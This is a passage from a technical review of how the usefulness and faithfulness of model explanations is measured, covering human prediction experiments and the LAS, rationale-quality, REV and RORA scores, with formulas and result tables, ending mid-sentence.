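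The other review, also rated positive, began "A bittersweet film". In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary", two other words changed, and the classifier's output became negative. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as its rule, and readers could use it to predict the output when the word was present but not when it was missing. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct, and no method improved on the first round.

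### Whether participants could tell which explanations helped

Participants also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on how well they showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite got some of the highest ratings, with averages of 4.5 for reviews and 5.1 for census records, but it did not clearly improve predictions on either.

Hase and Bansal checked directly whether participants were more often right in the counterfactual test when they had rated the explanation highly. Moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for census records. The study therefore found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, but it doesn't rule out a gain of five points of accuracy per rating point, which would make ratings quite informative.

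### Helping people find the right answer

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested free-text explanations, but asked people to give the correct answer instead of predicting the model's. Five crowd workers answered each question, read a model's explanation and answered again. The researchers called an explanation "useful" if the majority answer changed from wrong to right, "not useful" if the second majority answer was wrong, and "unsure" if both were right, because people may not have needed the explanation.

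The table shows the results for StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Model's own accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.0% | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| T5-3B | 56.7% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% |
| T5-Large | 67.0% | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% |

T5-Large answered the most questions correctly but wrote the fewest useful explanations. On OBQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, 15.3% of the three models' explanations were useful and 54.9% were not.

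These shares aren't enough to calculate the net gain in accuracy, because "not useful" covers both people who stayed wrong and people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The net gain is the "useful" share minus the share who switched from right to wrong, so it could be well below 20 points.

An explanation can also fail this test and still help people predict the model. One question was whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. The correct answer is no. According to the explanation, the two had recorded together and Atkins was known as a good friend. The researchers classed the explanation as not useful, but a reader could reasonably infer from it that the model had answered yes.

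False explanations can also be useful by this definition. For the question of whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, one explanation dated the start of the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early. It still led people to the correct answer, "yes".

Joshi and colleagues found almost no relationship between an explanation's usefulness and its similarity to the human-written one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association with BERTScore was 0.041 for StrategyQA and 0.055 for OBQA. Usefulness was just as weakly associated with whether the model had answered correctly.

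They then tested whether people could apply an explanation to related questions. To make these questions, they reworded the original, changed it so that the answer flipped, or wrote a new one that needed similar reasoning. Useful explanations raised people's accuracy on these questions, while "not useful" ones often lowered it. This suggests that people learned more from the useful explanations than the answer to a single question.

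The researchers built an automatic score, GEN-U, on this idea by having language models answer the related questions with and without the explanation. Its association with usefulness to people was 0.23, higher than BERTScore's but still low. When they trained T5-Large to increase this score, the share of useful explanations rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. The model's own accuracy fell by two points.

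### Summaries, medical advice and reasoning text

People can't be expected to predict the exact wording of a long text, so studies of longer outputs need a looser test. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, had GPT-4 Turbo summarize news articles and explain its approach. An explanation might state that a summary should include the key event. Annotators then read the model's summary of a different article and checked whether each point held. On average, 81% of the points held when the model explained before summarizing and 89% when it explained afterwards. For medical advice, the figures were 51% and 59%, respectively.

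The study had no comparison without explanations, so it doesn't measure a simulatability gain. Most readers would expect a news summary to include the key event even without an explanation. The medical results are less certain, because the program that split explanations into separate points did so correctly for only 57% of medical explanations, compared with 96% of news explanations.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of a model's reasoning affect later parts. They took the text that two reasoning models wrote while solving simple math problems, deleted one sentence, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as having influenced it. Participants had to pick the only one of four earlier sentences that had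 influenced a later one. The 80 participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They did better on text from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on text from Qwen-3 (20.9%).

In one example, the later sentence states that each sprint is 60 meters. Deleting an earlier sentence that gives this distance didn't change the later one, presumably because the problem also gives it. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change it. A reader who picked the sentence with the distance would be wrong about the effect of deleting it, but the model could still have used that sentence when it was there. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can't predict the effects of such deletions, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model uses its text. The experiment also can't show whether reading the text helps, because nobody made the same guesses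 without it.

### Confidence without accuracy

Explanations can make people more confident in their predictions without making the predictions much better. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted a model's answers to changed questions and were told not to give their own answers. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

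Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied the related task of judging whether a model's answer is right. They showed high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to science and math problems that most participants couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

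| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and the full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

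In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who read the reasoning text accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the results don't quite support their conclusion that such text is persuasive but not informative. But with about 200 judgments per group, a difference in accuracy between two groups has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so none of the gains in the last column is conclusive. Arguments for and against the answer look promising, because only the group that saw them accepted noticeably fewer wrong answers than the group that saw the answer alone, but that difference could also be chance.

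Participants said that the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written that argument afterwards. When participants found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted more of the answers (86.7%, compared with 35.6% when they didn't) but judged a smaller share correctly (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

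### What limits these experiments

A gain in a prediction test is direct evidence that an explanation helped the people tested on the items used, but it is uncertain how far the gain extends to other people or items. Hase and Bansal recruited students with some technical training because the explanations involve probabilities, and laypeople might have gained less. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used only seven questions, and for several of them the model gives one answer very often.

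Larger studies would give more precise results, but reducing a margin of error from nine points to three takes about nine times as many participants. People also can't repeat the same experiment, because they remember what they have learned about the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore needed a new worker for every set of 100 images. They paid each worker about $3.44, for a total under $1,000 before fees, but recruitment was slow because few workers accept such long tasks. Joshi and colleagues needed several rounds of recruitment and testing to find workers who understood the task and agreed with each other.

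The trained simulator of Hase, Zhang and colleagues avoids most of these costs, though they still used human experts to check it.

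## Trained simulators and the leakage-adjusted score

Hase and colleagues replaced the human observer with T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model that they trained to predict the task model's output. This simulator learns from thousands of inputs, each paired with the task model's explanation and its actual output, even when that output is wrong. It can therefore learn far more of the patterns in the task model's behavior than a person who studies 16 examples.

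The researchers needed three predictions for every item: one from the input alone, one from the explanation alone and one from both together. They used a single simulator for all three. During training, they randomly removed the whole input or the whole explanation from some examples. Without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on explanations and predicted worse from the input alone than a model trained only on inputs. That would have exaggerated the benefit of explanations. If a well-trained simulator is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 5 points. If poor training lowers the first figure to 70%, the gain appears to be 15 points.

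*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem another way, by training two simulators, one with explanations and one without.

### How often explanations give away the answer

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5 to predict the correct label from human explanations alone. On e-SNLI it was right 97.67% of the time, slightly more often than Camburu and colleagues' classifier (96.83%). It was right 84.84% of the time on CoS-E version 1.0, which has three answer options, and 68.63% on version 1.11, which has five. Hase and colleagues likewise estimated with their simulator that human explanations leak the answer in about 97% of e-SNLI cases and 85% of CoS-E cases.

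An explanation can support a label without leaking it. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person." Given the premise "A woman is in the park", this explains both why "A person is in the park" is an entailment and why "There is no person in the park" is a contradiction. A reader needs to see the premise and hypothesis to know which label it supports. But the e-SNLI workers were instructed to write explanations that make sense on their own, which can reveal the label, and phrases such as "does not imply" often reveal it too.

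As a result, e-SNLI explanations can almost replace the input. When Wiegreffe and colleagues added the sentence pairs to the human explanations they gave T5, its accuracy rose by only about one point, to 98.72%. On version 1.11 of CoS-E, adding the question raised accuracy by 12 points, to 80.84%. A simulator's accuracy on e-SNLI is therefore a poor measure of explanation quality unless researchers account for leakage.

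### Adjusting for leakage

Hase and colleagues describe three reasons why a simulator might predict an output correctly. The input may make the output easy to guess, the explanation may give the output away (leakage), or the content of the explanation may help the simulator work out the output from the input. They want to measure only the third. To remove the effect of easy inputs, they subtract the simulator's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it. To remove the effect of leakage, they use a method from causal inference and compare cases with similar leakage, as a medical researcher might compare patients of the same age if older patients were more likely to receive a drug.

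They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator predicts the output correctly from the explanation alone. For item $i$, let $s_i(x,z)$ be 1 if the simulator is right when it sees the input $x$ and the explanation $z$, and 0 if it is wrong. Let $s_i(x)$ be the same for the input alone. With $n_1$ leaking and $n_0$ non-leaking items, the leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) is

$$g_i = s_i(x,z) - s_i(x), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\ \text{leaking}} g_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\ \text{non-leaking}} g_i\right)$$

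For a single item, $g_i$ is 1 if the explanation corrected the simulator's prediction, −1 if it spoiled a correct one and 0 if it made no difference. LAS averages these values within each group and then averages the two results. Suppose a test has ten items:

| | Items | Right from the input alone | Right with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 6 | 8 | +0.25 |
| Non-leaking | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.50 |
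| All | 10 | 8 | 9 | +0.10 |

The explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 80% to 90%, a raw gain of 0.10. But LAS is (0.25 − 0.50)/2, or −0.125, because the explanations helped only where they revealed the answer.

The whole difference comes from the equal weights. If each group counted in proportion to its size, the score would be 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.50 = +0.10, the same as the raw gain. Equal weights keep the larger group from dominating, but they make the score depend heavily on a few items when one group is small. In the example, LAS would be +0.125 if the explanation had not misled the simulator on one non-leaking item. If 97% of explanations leak, as on e-SNLI, each non-leaking item counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one.

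Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty. If all but one leak, the score can be very high or very low, although they say it will be high. Suppose 999 explanations leak, with an average gain of 0.05, and one does not. LAS is about 0.53 if that one explanation helps the simulator, 0.03 if it makes no difference and −0.48 if it misleads the simulator.

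The test for leakage is also imprecise. With three answer options, a simulator will guess right a third of the time even when the explanation contains no hint of the answer, so about 13 of every 40 such explanations will be classed as leaking by chance. On CoS-E, the simulator also worked best when its training included no examples with the explanation alone, which means it was not trained to make the prediction that decides whether an explanation is classed as leaking.

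Dividing explanations into only two groups seems to matter less. When Hase and colleagues sorted them into between 2 and 100 groups by how strongly the explanation alone pointed to the output, LAS typically changed by less than one point.

A harder problem is that an explanation may give away the answer because its reasoning is good. The crowd worker's sentence about the stick points to a contradiction because it explains why someone holding a stick can't be empty-handed. Hase and colleagues' method treats leakage as separate from content, but the two are hard to tell apart in cases like this.

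Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, tested whether LAS detects explanations that must be bad. They trained a model to explain whether a sentence fits an image, then compared its explanations when it was given the image, the sentence and the label with those it wrote when given only the label. The label-only explanations can only be generic, because the model doesn't know what the image or the sentence contains. Yet they had a LAS of 0.068, compared with 0.047 for the explanations written with all three inputs. The difference is small, but a good measure should have clearly favoured the fully informed explanations. Sia and colleagues were proposing a rival measure, which did rank the two sets correctly.

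Researchers have continued to use LAS, for example in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024). Others have designed scores to address its weaknesses. *RORA* (2024) targets leakage. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) found that LAS rates even vacuous rationales highly, and they proposed a different score in *REV*.

### What the score found

Hase and colleagues compared four ways of producing explanations, all built from T5. In two of them, a single model learns both to answer and to explain. One version writes the explanation from the input alone, and the other writes it for the answer the model has chosen. The remaining two methods use explanations to reach the answer. In one, which follows Rajani and colleagues, one model writes an explanation from the question, and a second model reads both and answers. In the other, the first model writes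 an explanation for every possible answer, and the second model reads each answer with its explanation and chooses the best one.

The table shows LAS in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The "accuracy" columns show how often the simulator was right when it saw both the input and the explanation. SNLI is the collection of sentence pairs for which e-SNLI provides explanations. For human explanations, the simulator had to predict the human label.

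| Explanations | LAS: SNLI | LAS: CommonsenseQA | Accuracy: SNLI | Accuracy: CommonsenseQA | BLEU: SNLI | BLEU: CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 98.36% | 90.11% | – | – |
| One model, explains from the input | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 93.72% | 81.05% | 19.54 | 6.33 |
| One model, explains its answer | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 99.97% | 92.31% | 19.41 | 5.43 |
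| Two models, one explanation | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 93.87% | 82.21% | 19.96 | 7.12 |
| Two models, one explanation per answer | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 99.84% | 88.53% | 20.94 | 7.14 |

On SNLI, the two single-model systems have almost the same BLEU score, 19.54 and 19.41, but their LAS differs by 20 points. The first system did badly because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. This system writes the explanation without being given its own answer, so the explanation can easily be inconsistent with the answer.

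On CommonsenseQA, one of the systems is a single model that explains its answer. The simulator predicted this model's answers better than those of any other system, and even better than it predicted people's answers from human explanations. But 85.58% of the model's explanations leaked, and its LAS, which adjusts for this leakage, is slightly negative.

The system that writes an explanation for every answer did best of the systems on both datasets, and Hase and colleagues call its scores roughly human-level. They repeated the training twice with different random starting points to see how much the results depended on chance. The description is fair for SNLI, where the three scores were 6.74, 4.93 and 5.14 for this system and 4.31, 1.68 and 5.34 for human explanations. On CommonsenseQA, the system scored lower than human explanations every time, with 10.32, 7.24 and 13.43 against 14.73, 15.46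 and 16.16.

The −15.83 also looks like an outlier, because the same system scored −5.55 and −4.66 in the repeat runs. In those runs it still scored below the single model that explains its answer, which got 2.12 and 2.21, but the gap was about 7 points instead of 20.

LAS also depends on the choice of simulator. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa on SNLI, the LAS of the same human explanations of the same labels fell from 4.31 to −1.09, with a margin of error of 2.69. Sia and colleagues object to measures of this kind because the score can change when only the simulator changes. Their objection is serious if LAS is supposed to measure faithfulness, which depends only on the explanation and the task model. It matters less if LAS measures usefulness, since an explanation can help one reader more than another.

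Scores on different datasets aren't comparable either, because there is less room for improvement when the simulator can already guess most outputs from the input. If a simulator is right on 95% of leaking items without explanations, even perfect explanations can add only 5 percentage points in that group.

### Training a model to explain itself to a simulator

Hase and colleagues then trained the two single-model systems to write explanations that help the simulator. If the only goal were a correct prediction, the easiest solution would be to state the answer. They therefore added a penalty for explanations that reveal the answer on their own. With $p$ for the probability that the simulator assigns to the task model's output, training minimizes

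$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\alpha \log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, z_i) - (1-\alpha)\log p(\hat{y}_i \mid z_i)\Big]$$

The first term rewards explanations that, together with the input, make the output predictable, and the second penalizes explanations that make it predictable on their own. The researchers set $\alpha$, which balances the two terms, to 0.8 or 0.9. The systems also continued to learn from correct labels and human explanations.

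An explanation consists of separate words, so the researchers can't improve it through small, continuous adjustments, as ordinary training requires. They tried treating the choice of each word as a smooth function when calculating how to adjust the model. They also tried reinforcement learning, which makes explanations with high rewards more likely.

| | SNLI, explains from the input | SNLI, explains its answer | CommonsenseQA, explains from the input | CommonsenseQA, explains its answer |
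|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS before | −15.83 | 4.34 | −7.07 | −1.31 |
| With the smooth approximation | −10.08 | 3.03 | −6.32 | 3.08 |
| With reinforcement learning | −10.80 | −0.61 | −5.04 | −9.15 |

The smooth approximation reduced leakage. For the CommonsenseQA system that explains its answer, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21%. But only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant, an improvement from −15.83 to −10.08. This result is doubtful because the same system without the extra training scored −5.55 and −4.66 in the repeated runs. Reinforcement learning was unstable and sometimes made the scores much worse.

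Hase returned to this idea with much larger models in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026). The method rewards a model's reasoning when it helps a simulator predict the model's answer to a changed question. In one version, the original prompt contains a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the changed prompt leaves it out. The simulator reads the reasoning from the original prompt and predicts whether the answer would be the same without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model tries to rewrite the reasoning, and training uses the successful rewrites as good examples and the failed originals as bad ones.

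On sentence pairs from SNLI, this raised a combined score for detecting influences and avoiding false alarms by about 35 points. For more varied changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. This difference makes sense because the first test only requires the reasoning to state whether the cue affected the answer, and the rewriting instructions tell the model to state this openly. Learning to do this is valuable, but it is much narrower than learning to explain how the model will answer related questions. The improvement also didn't extend to cues that argue against an answer.

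### Whether people agree with the simulator

A trained simulator is a good substitute for people only if the same explanations help both. To check this, three of the researchers on the LAS paper took the simulator's role for 600 items. For each item, one saw only the input, another only the explanation, and the third both, for a total of 1,800 predictions. The items included explanations written by people and by the system that writes one for every answer.

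In 468 cases (78%), the researchers and T5 agreed about whether an explanation leaked, with a rank correlation of 0.53. In most of the disagreements, a person could guess the output from the explanation alone but T5 could not. T5 therefore probably underestimates how much explanations leak to people.

They agreed much less about whether an explanation helped. The rank correlation for the item-level scores of −1, 0 and 1 was 0.29.

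| | People: misled | People: no difference | People: helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5: misled | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| T5: no difference | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| T5: helped | 5 | 104 | 50 |

Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped people. Often the person could already predict the output from the input. Most explanations that misled T5 made no difference to people. But when an explanation affected both, it affected them in the same way in 73 of 84 cases.

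The comparison isn't entirely fair to T5, because it had trained on the systems' outputs and the researchers had not. People were better at predicting human labels and T5 was better at predicting model outputs, with an average difference in accuracy of nearly 13 points. This suggests that T5 had learned patterns in the models' behavior that people would not notice. The check was also done on individual items, so it can't show whether people would rank whole systems in the same order as LAS does.

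Hase and colleagues also collected crowd ratings for 200 questions and 200 sentence pairs. Workers saw five explanations per example, one from each system and one from a person, without knowing the source of each. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for how well it explained why someone had picked the answer. The researchers discarded the responses of workers who gave high ratings to explanations that contradicted their answers, which left 902 responses.

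The ratings did not follow LAS. On CommonsenseQA, leaking explanations received an average rating of 2.58 when they had helped the simulator, 2.65 when they had made no difference and 2.39 when they had misled it. These differences are within the margins of error, and the other groups show no clear trend. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. After the researchers accounted for the simulator's other predictions, leaking explanations were rated about 0.2 points higher than non-leaking ones on CommonsenseQA and 0.3 points higher on SNLI.

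Hase and colleagues point out that good explanations tend to leak, so this preference is not necessarily a mistake. The ratings also don't show that LAS is wrong, since Hase and Bansal had already found no sign that ratings predict usefulness. But the ratings don't support LAS either, so the only evidence from people that it measures the right thing is the correlation of 0.29.

### Predicting the correct label instead

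Wiegreffe and colleagues changed the target of the prediction. Instead of training an evaluator to predict the task model's output, $\hat{y}$, they trained it to predict the correct label, $y^*$. Their rationale-quality score is

$$\text{rationale quality} = \text{accuracy}(y^* \mid x, z) - \text{accuracy}(y^* \mid x)$$

The researchers made the change to study a model while adding noise to its input. With enough noise, the model's output became gibberish with no recognizable answer, so an evaluator had nothing to predict, whereas the correct label is always available. The score is not adjusted for leakage. One researcher scored 60 items from each of two datasets by hand and agreed with the automatic score on 82.5% of them.

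A drawback of the rationale-quality test is that an explanation can lower the score by helping a simulator predict the model's wrong answer. Suppose the task model labels the stick pair "neutral" and explains that the adult may put the stick down before leaving. This explanation should help a simulator predict "neutral". But the rationale-quality test treats "contradiction" as the right answer, so the item counts as −1 if the evaluator would choose "contradiction" from the sentences alone but chooses a different label after seeing the explanation.

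Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may therefore result from bad explanations or wrong answers. Their results suggest that wrong answers have a large effect. The table shows the scores of human explanations and of a T5 model that outputs an answer and then an explanation. The last row is the model's own accuracy minus that of a T5 model trained only to answer.

| | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
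|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of human explanations | 7.77 | 21.26 | 19.09 |
| Quality of the model's explanations | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |
| Difference in accuracy on the task | −0.14 | −4.32 | −6.14 |

If every explanation conveyed the model's answer and the evaluator always followed it, the evaluator would be right as often as the model, and the score would equal the value in the last row. The actual scores are close to that. Explanations that communicate the model's answers very well could therefore produce these negative values, so the values are not evidence that the explanations are bad.

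The score is more informative when two systems make similar numbers of errors, or when the goal is to help people find the right answer. For studying a model's errors, it has the same weakness as overlap with human explanations.

### Whether the answer and the explanation belong together

Wiegreffe and colleagues used the score in two tests of whether a model's answers and explanations come from related processes. They reasoned that a model trained to answer and explain could learn the two tasks separately, so its explanations could be unrelated to how it chose its answers.

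In the first test, the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the answer and the explanation are related, both should get worse at about the same noise level. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation at low noise levels. At a higher level, it no longer gave a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across version 1.0 of CoS-E, accuracy and rationale quality both fell sharply at about this level, and the researchers reached similar conclusions for the other two datasets.

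This is weak evidence of a connection. The same part of the network processes the input for both tasks, so enough noise would ruin both outputs even if the model relied on different input words for each.

In the second test, the researchers calculated how strongly a tiny change in each input word would affect the answer, and did the same for the explanation. They then hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most for the answer, retrained the model and measured the quality of its explanations. They also hid the words that mattered most for the explanation and measured the accuracy of the answers. On all three datasets, hiding these words reduced explanation quality and answer accuracy more than hiding random words did.

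The answer and the explanation therefore depend on some of the same words, so they can't come from two completely separate processes. But a word like "hamburger" would matter to almost any answer and any explanation, including an invented one. Wiegreffe and colleagues call their tests a necessary check for faithfulness, and a model can pass both without being faithful. Sia and colleagues add that a model may write a different explanation whenever its label changes. The label and the explanation would then be closely associated whether or not the explanation was true.

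### Withholding the explanation during the test

Pruthi and colleagues avoid leakage more simply. Their simulator, which they call a student, sees explanations during training but not during the test, so to do well it has to learn something from them that applies to new inputs. They compare the student to applicants who study a university's past admission decisions. Reasons for those decisions are useful if they help the applicants predict future ones, which a reason that only restates the decision would not do.

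They tested this on highlighted words in film reviews. One set of highlights was deliberately empty of content. It marked the first tenth of the words if the task model's prediction was positive and the second tenth if it was negative, so a simulator that saw these highlights during the test could determine every prediction from their position. After training on 1,000 reviews with these highlights, a student matched the task model on 82.8% of new reviews, compared with 91.5% for a student trained without explanations and 93.9% for one trained with the words with the highest attention weights highlighted.

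The method depends on how the student uses the explanations. The researchers trained it to pay attention to the highlighted words, a technique with no direct equivalent for free text. They also ran a similar test with 30 people, who studied 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the model's output for 20 new ones. Those who had seen random highlights were right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had seen attention highlights and 68% for those who had seen LIME highlights. With so few people, none of the differences was statistically significant.

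*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the method to question-answering models. It trains one student model on the model's answers alone and another on its answers and explanations, then tests both on changed questions. It compares the results with those of a language model that reads the explanation during the test. For explanations that fill in a template with the most important words, the two methods agreed weakly or ranked models in opposite orders. An explanation can help a reader with one case without teaching a student anything useful for later cases.

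## Scores that discount restating the answer

StrategyQA includes the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation says that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people, and that people can ride horses. A restatement such as "The answer is True" explains nothing, but any simulator that reads it will answer correctly. LAS is undefined when every explanation gives the answer away like this. Two later scores, REV and RORA, try to measure only what an explanation adds beyond a restatement. Both replace accuracy with a measure of uncertainty called conditional V-information.

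### Uncertainty instead of accuracy

Accuracy records only whether a predictor's top choice is right. If an explanation raises the predictor's confidence in the right answer from 60% to 90%, accuracy doesn't change. The logarithm of the probability does. With $y$ for the label, $b$ for what the predictor already knows, $r$ for the rationale and $f$ for a predictor from a limited set $\mathcal{V}$, the definitions are

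$$H_{\text{without}} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[b](y)\big], \qquad H_{\text{with}} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[r, b](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}} = H_{\text{without}} - H_{\text{with}}$$

$H_{\text{without}}$ is the average uncertainty that remains when the best predictor in the set is given only $b$, and $H_{\text{with}}$ is what remains when the best predictor is also given the rationale. In practice, the set contains every predictor that training a particular model, such as T5, could produce. Conditional V-information, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$, is how much the rationale reduces the uncertainty.

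In natural logarithms, a confidence of 60% in the right answer corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.511, and 90% to 0.105. The explanation, which raised the predictor's confidence from 60% to 90%, therefore contributes 0.405. If it had lowered that confidence to 50%, it would have contributed −0.182.

The limit on the predictor matters because a predictor with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from most good explanations. If the answer to a math problem follows from the problem, such a predictor could compute it without a derivation, whereas a clear derivation can greatly improve the predictions of a limited model like T5.

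Switching to logarithms doesn't solve the problem of restatement. "The answer is True" might raise the predictor's confidence from 60% to 99%, contributing 0.501, more than the real explanation's 0.405. The solution has to come from the choice of $b$, as in REV, or from changes to the rationale, as in RORA.

### REV: comparing a rationale with a vacuous one

For every item, Chen and colleagues construct a vacuous rationale, $b$. When the question is where personal mushrooms stay fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", $b$ is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." A language model writes the rationales for questions like this one. For sentence pairs, a template joins the premise and the hypothesis with "implies", "contradicts" or "is not related to", and another model paraphrases the result so that the evaluators can't just learn the template.

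The researchers then train two evaluators, both versions of T5 Large, on correct labels and human explanations. One, $g'$, predicts the label from the vacuous rationale alone. The other, $g$, sees the vacuous rationale and the real one. The score for an item is

$$\text{REV} = \log g[r, b](y) - \log g'[b](y)$$

A positive score means the rationale adds support for the label, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it points away from the label. When the rationale comes from a task model, $y$ is that model's own answer, so an explanation of a wrong answer can score well. Wiegreffe and colleagues' rationale-quality score differs in this respect because it uses the correct label.

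Chen and colleagues scored human explanations and three kinds of T5 explanations. In the first kind, T5 is given the correct answer and explains it. In the other two, it chooses its own answer, either before or after writing the explanation.

| Dataset | Human | Model explains the correct answer | Model answers, then explains | Model explains, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
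| CoS-E 1.11 | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The low score for CoS-E fits what other researchers found when they read its explanations. On e-SNLI, even excellent explanations would probably have scored close to zero, because a vacuous rationale for a sentence pair already reveals the label and leaves very little uncertainty for an explanation to remove. Anyone who reads "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" can tell that the label is entailment. Chen and colleagues nevertheless take the scores near zero on e-SNLI as a sign of poor explanations too, because many of them follow templates such as "A implies B".

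Crowd workers rated the same four kinds of explanation for 230 ECQA questions. They decided whether the explanation justified the answer and, if it did, how much information it added. Their ranking matched REV's, with answer-then-explain above explain-then-answer. LAS and the rationale-quality score both ranked those two the other way round. This favors REV, but it concerns a single pair of systems whose REV scores differ by only 0.024.

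The sign of the REV score matched people's judgment of whether the explanation supported the answer for 80% of the 250 GPT-3 explanations that Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues had collected. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many explanations people accepted, since a score that was always positive would have matched every acceptance. REV does distinguish between explanations more finely than LAS and the rationale-quality score, which were exactly zero for 56% and 60% of the explanations, respectively.

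Chen and colleagues also applied REV to chains of thought for commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA, a Google model, answered 59% correctly, but GPT-3's average REV score was 0.92 and LaMDA's was 0.99. For each model, the chains of thought for right and wrong answers had similar scores. The chains of thought generally supported whatever answer the model gave.

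REV can give a high score to an explanation that only restates the answer, though it is designed to discount such explanations. In one example, the question is what is likely to happen if you do housework all day, and the correct answer is "get tired". T5's explanation was that "it's likely to happen if you are getting tired" when you do housework all day. This only restates the question and the answer, yet it scored 1.36, well above the average for human explanations in ECQA.

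*RORA* offers a likely reason. REV's evaluators see only the vacuous sentence made from the question, not the question itself, so an explanation that repeats the question may help them work out which part of that sentence is the answer. In an experiment in *RORA*, restating the question scored 0.436 on REV, higher than human explanations scored on either of the study's datasets.

### RORA: making the giveaway words useless

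RORA conditions on the question instead of a vacuous rationale, because a human reader would also have the question. It then tries to measure how much the rationale would help if the evaluator couldn't use the words that leak the answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a small, simple model to predict the label from the rationale alone, and calculate how much each word contributes to its predictions, averaged over the dataset. Words above a threshold count as leaking. The model has to be simple so that it learns shortcuts like "True" and can't learn to follow an argument.
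2. Have a version of T5 rewrite the leaking words once for each possible label. "The answer is True" becomes "The answer is False" in the copy for "False". A marked word that has little to do with the label usually comes back unchanged.
3. Train an evaluator on all the copies, always with the correct label as the target. The word "True" now appears in one copy and "False" in the other, so neither helps.
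4. Train a baseline model on the question alone. The score is the average log probability of the correct label under the evaluator, which reads the original rationale, minus the same quantity under the baseline.

In the third step, the evaluator $\Phi$ minimizes

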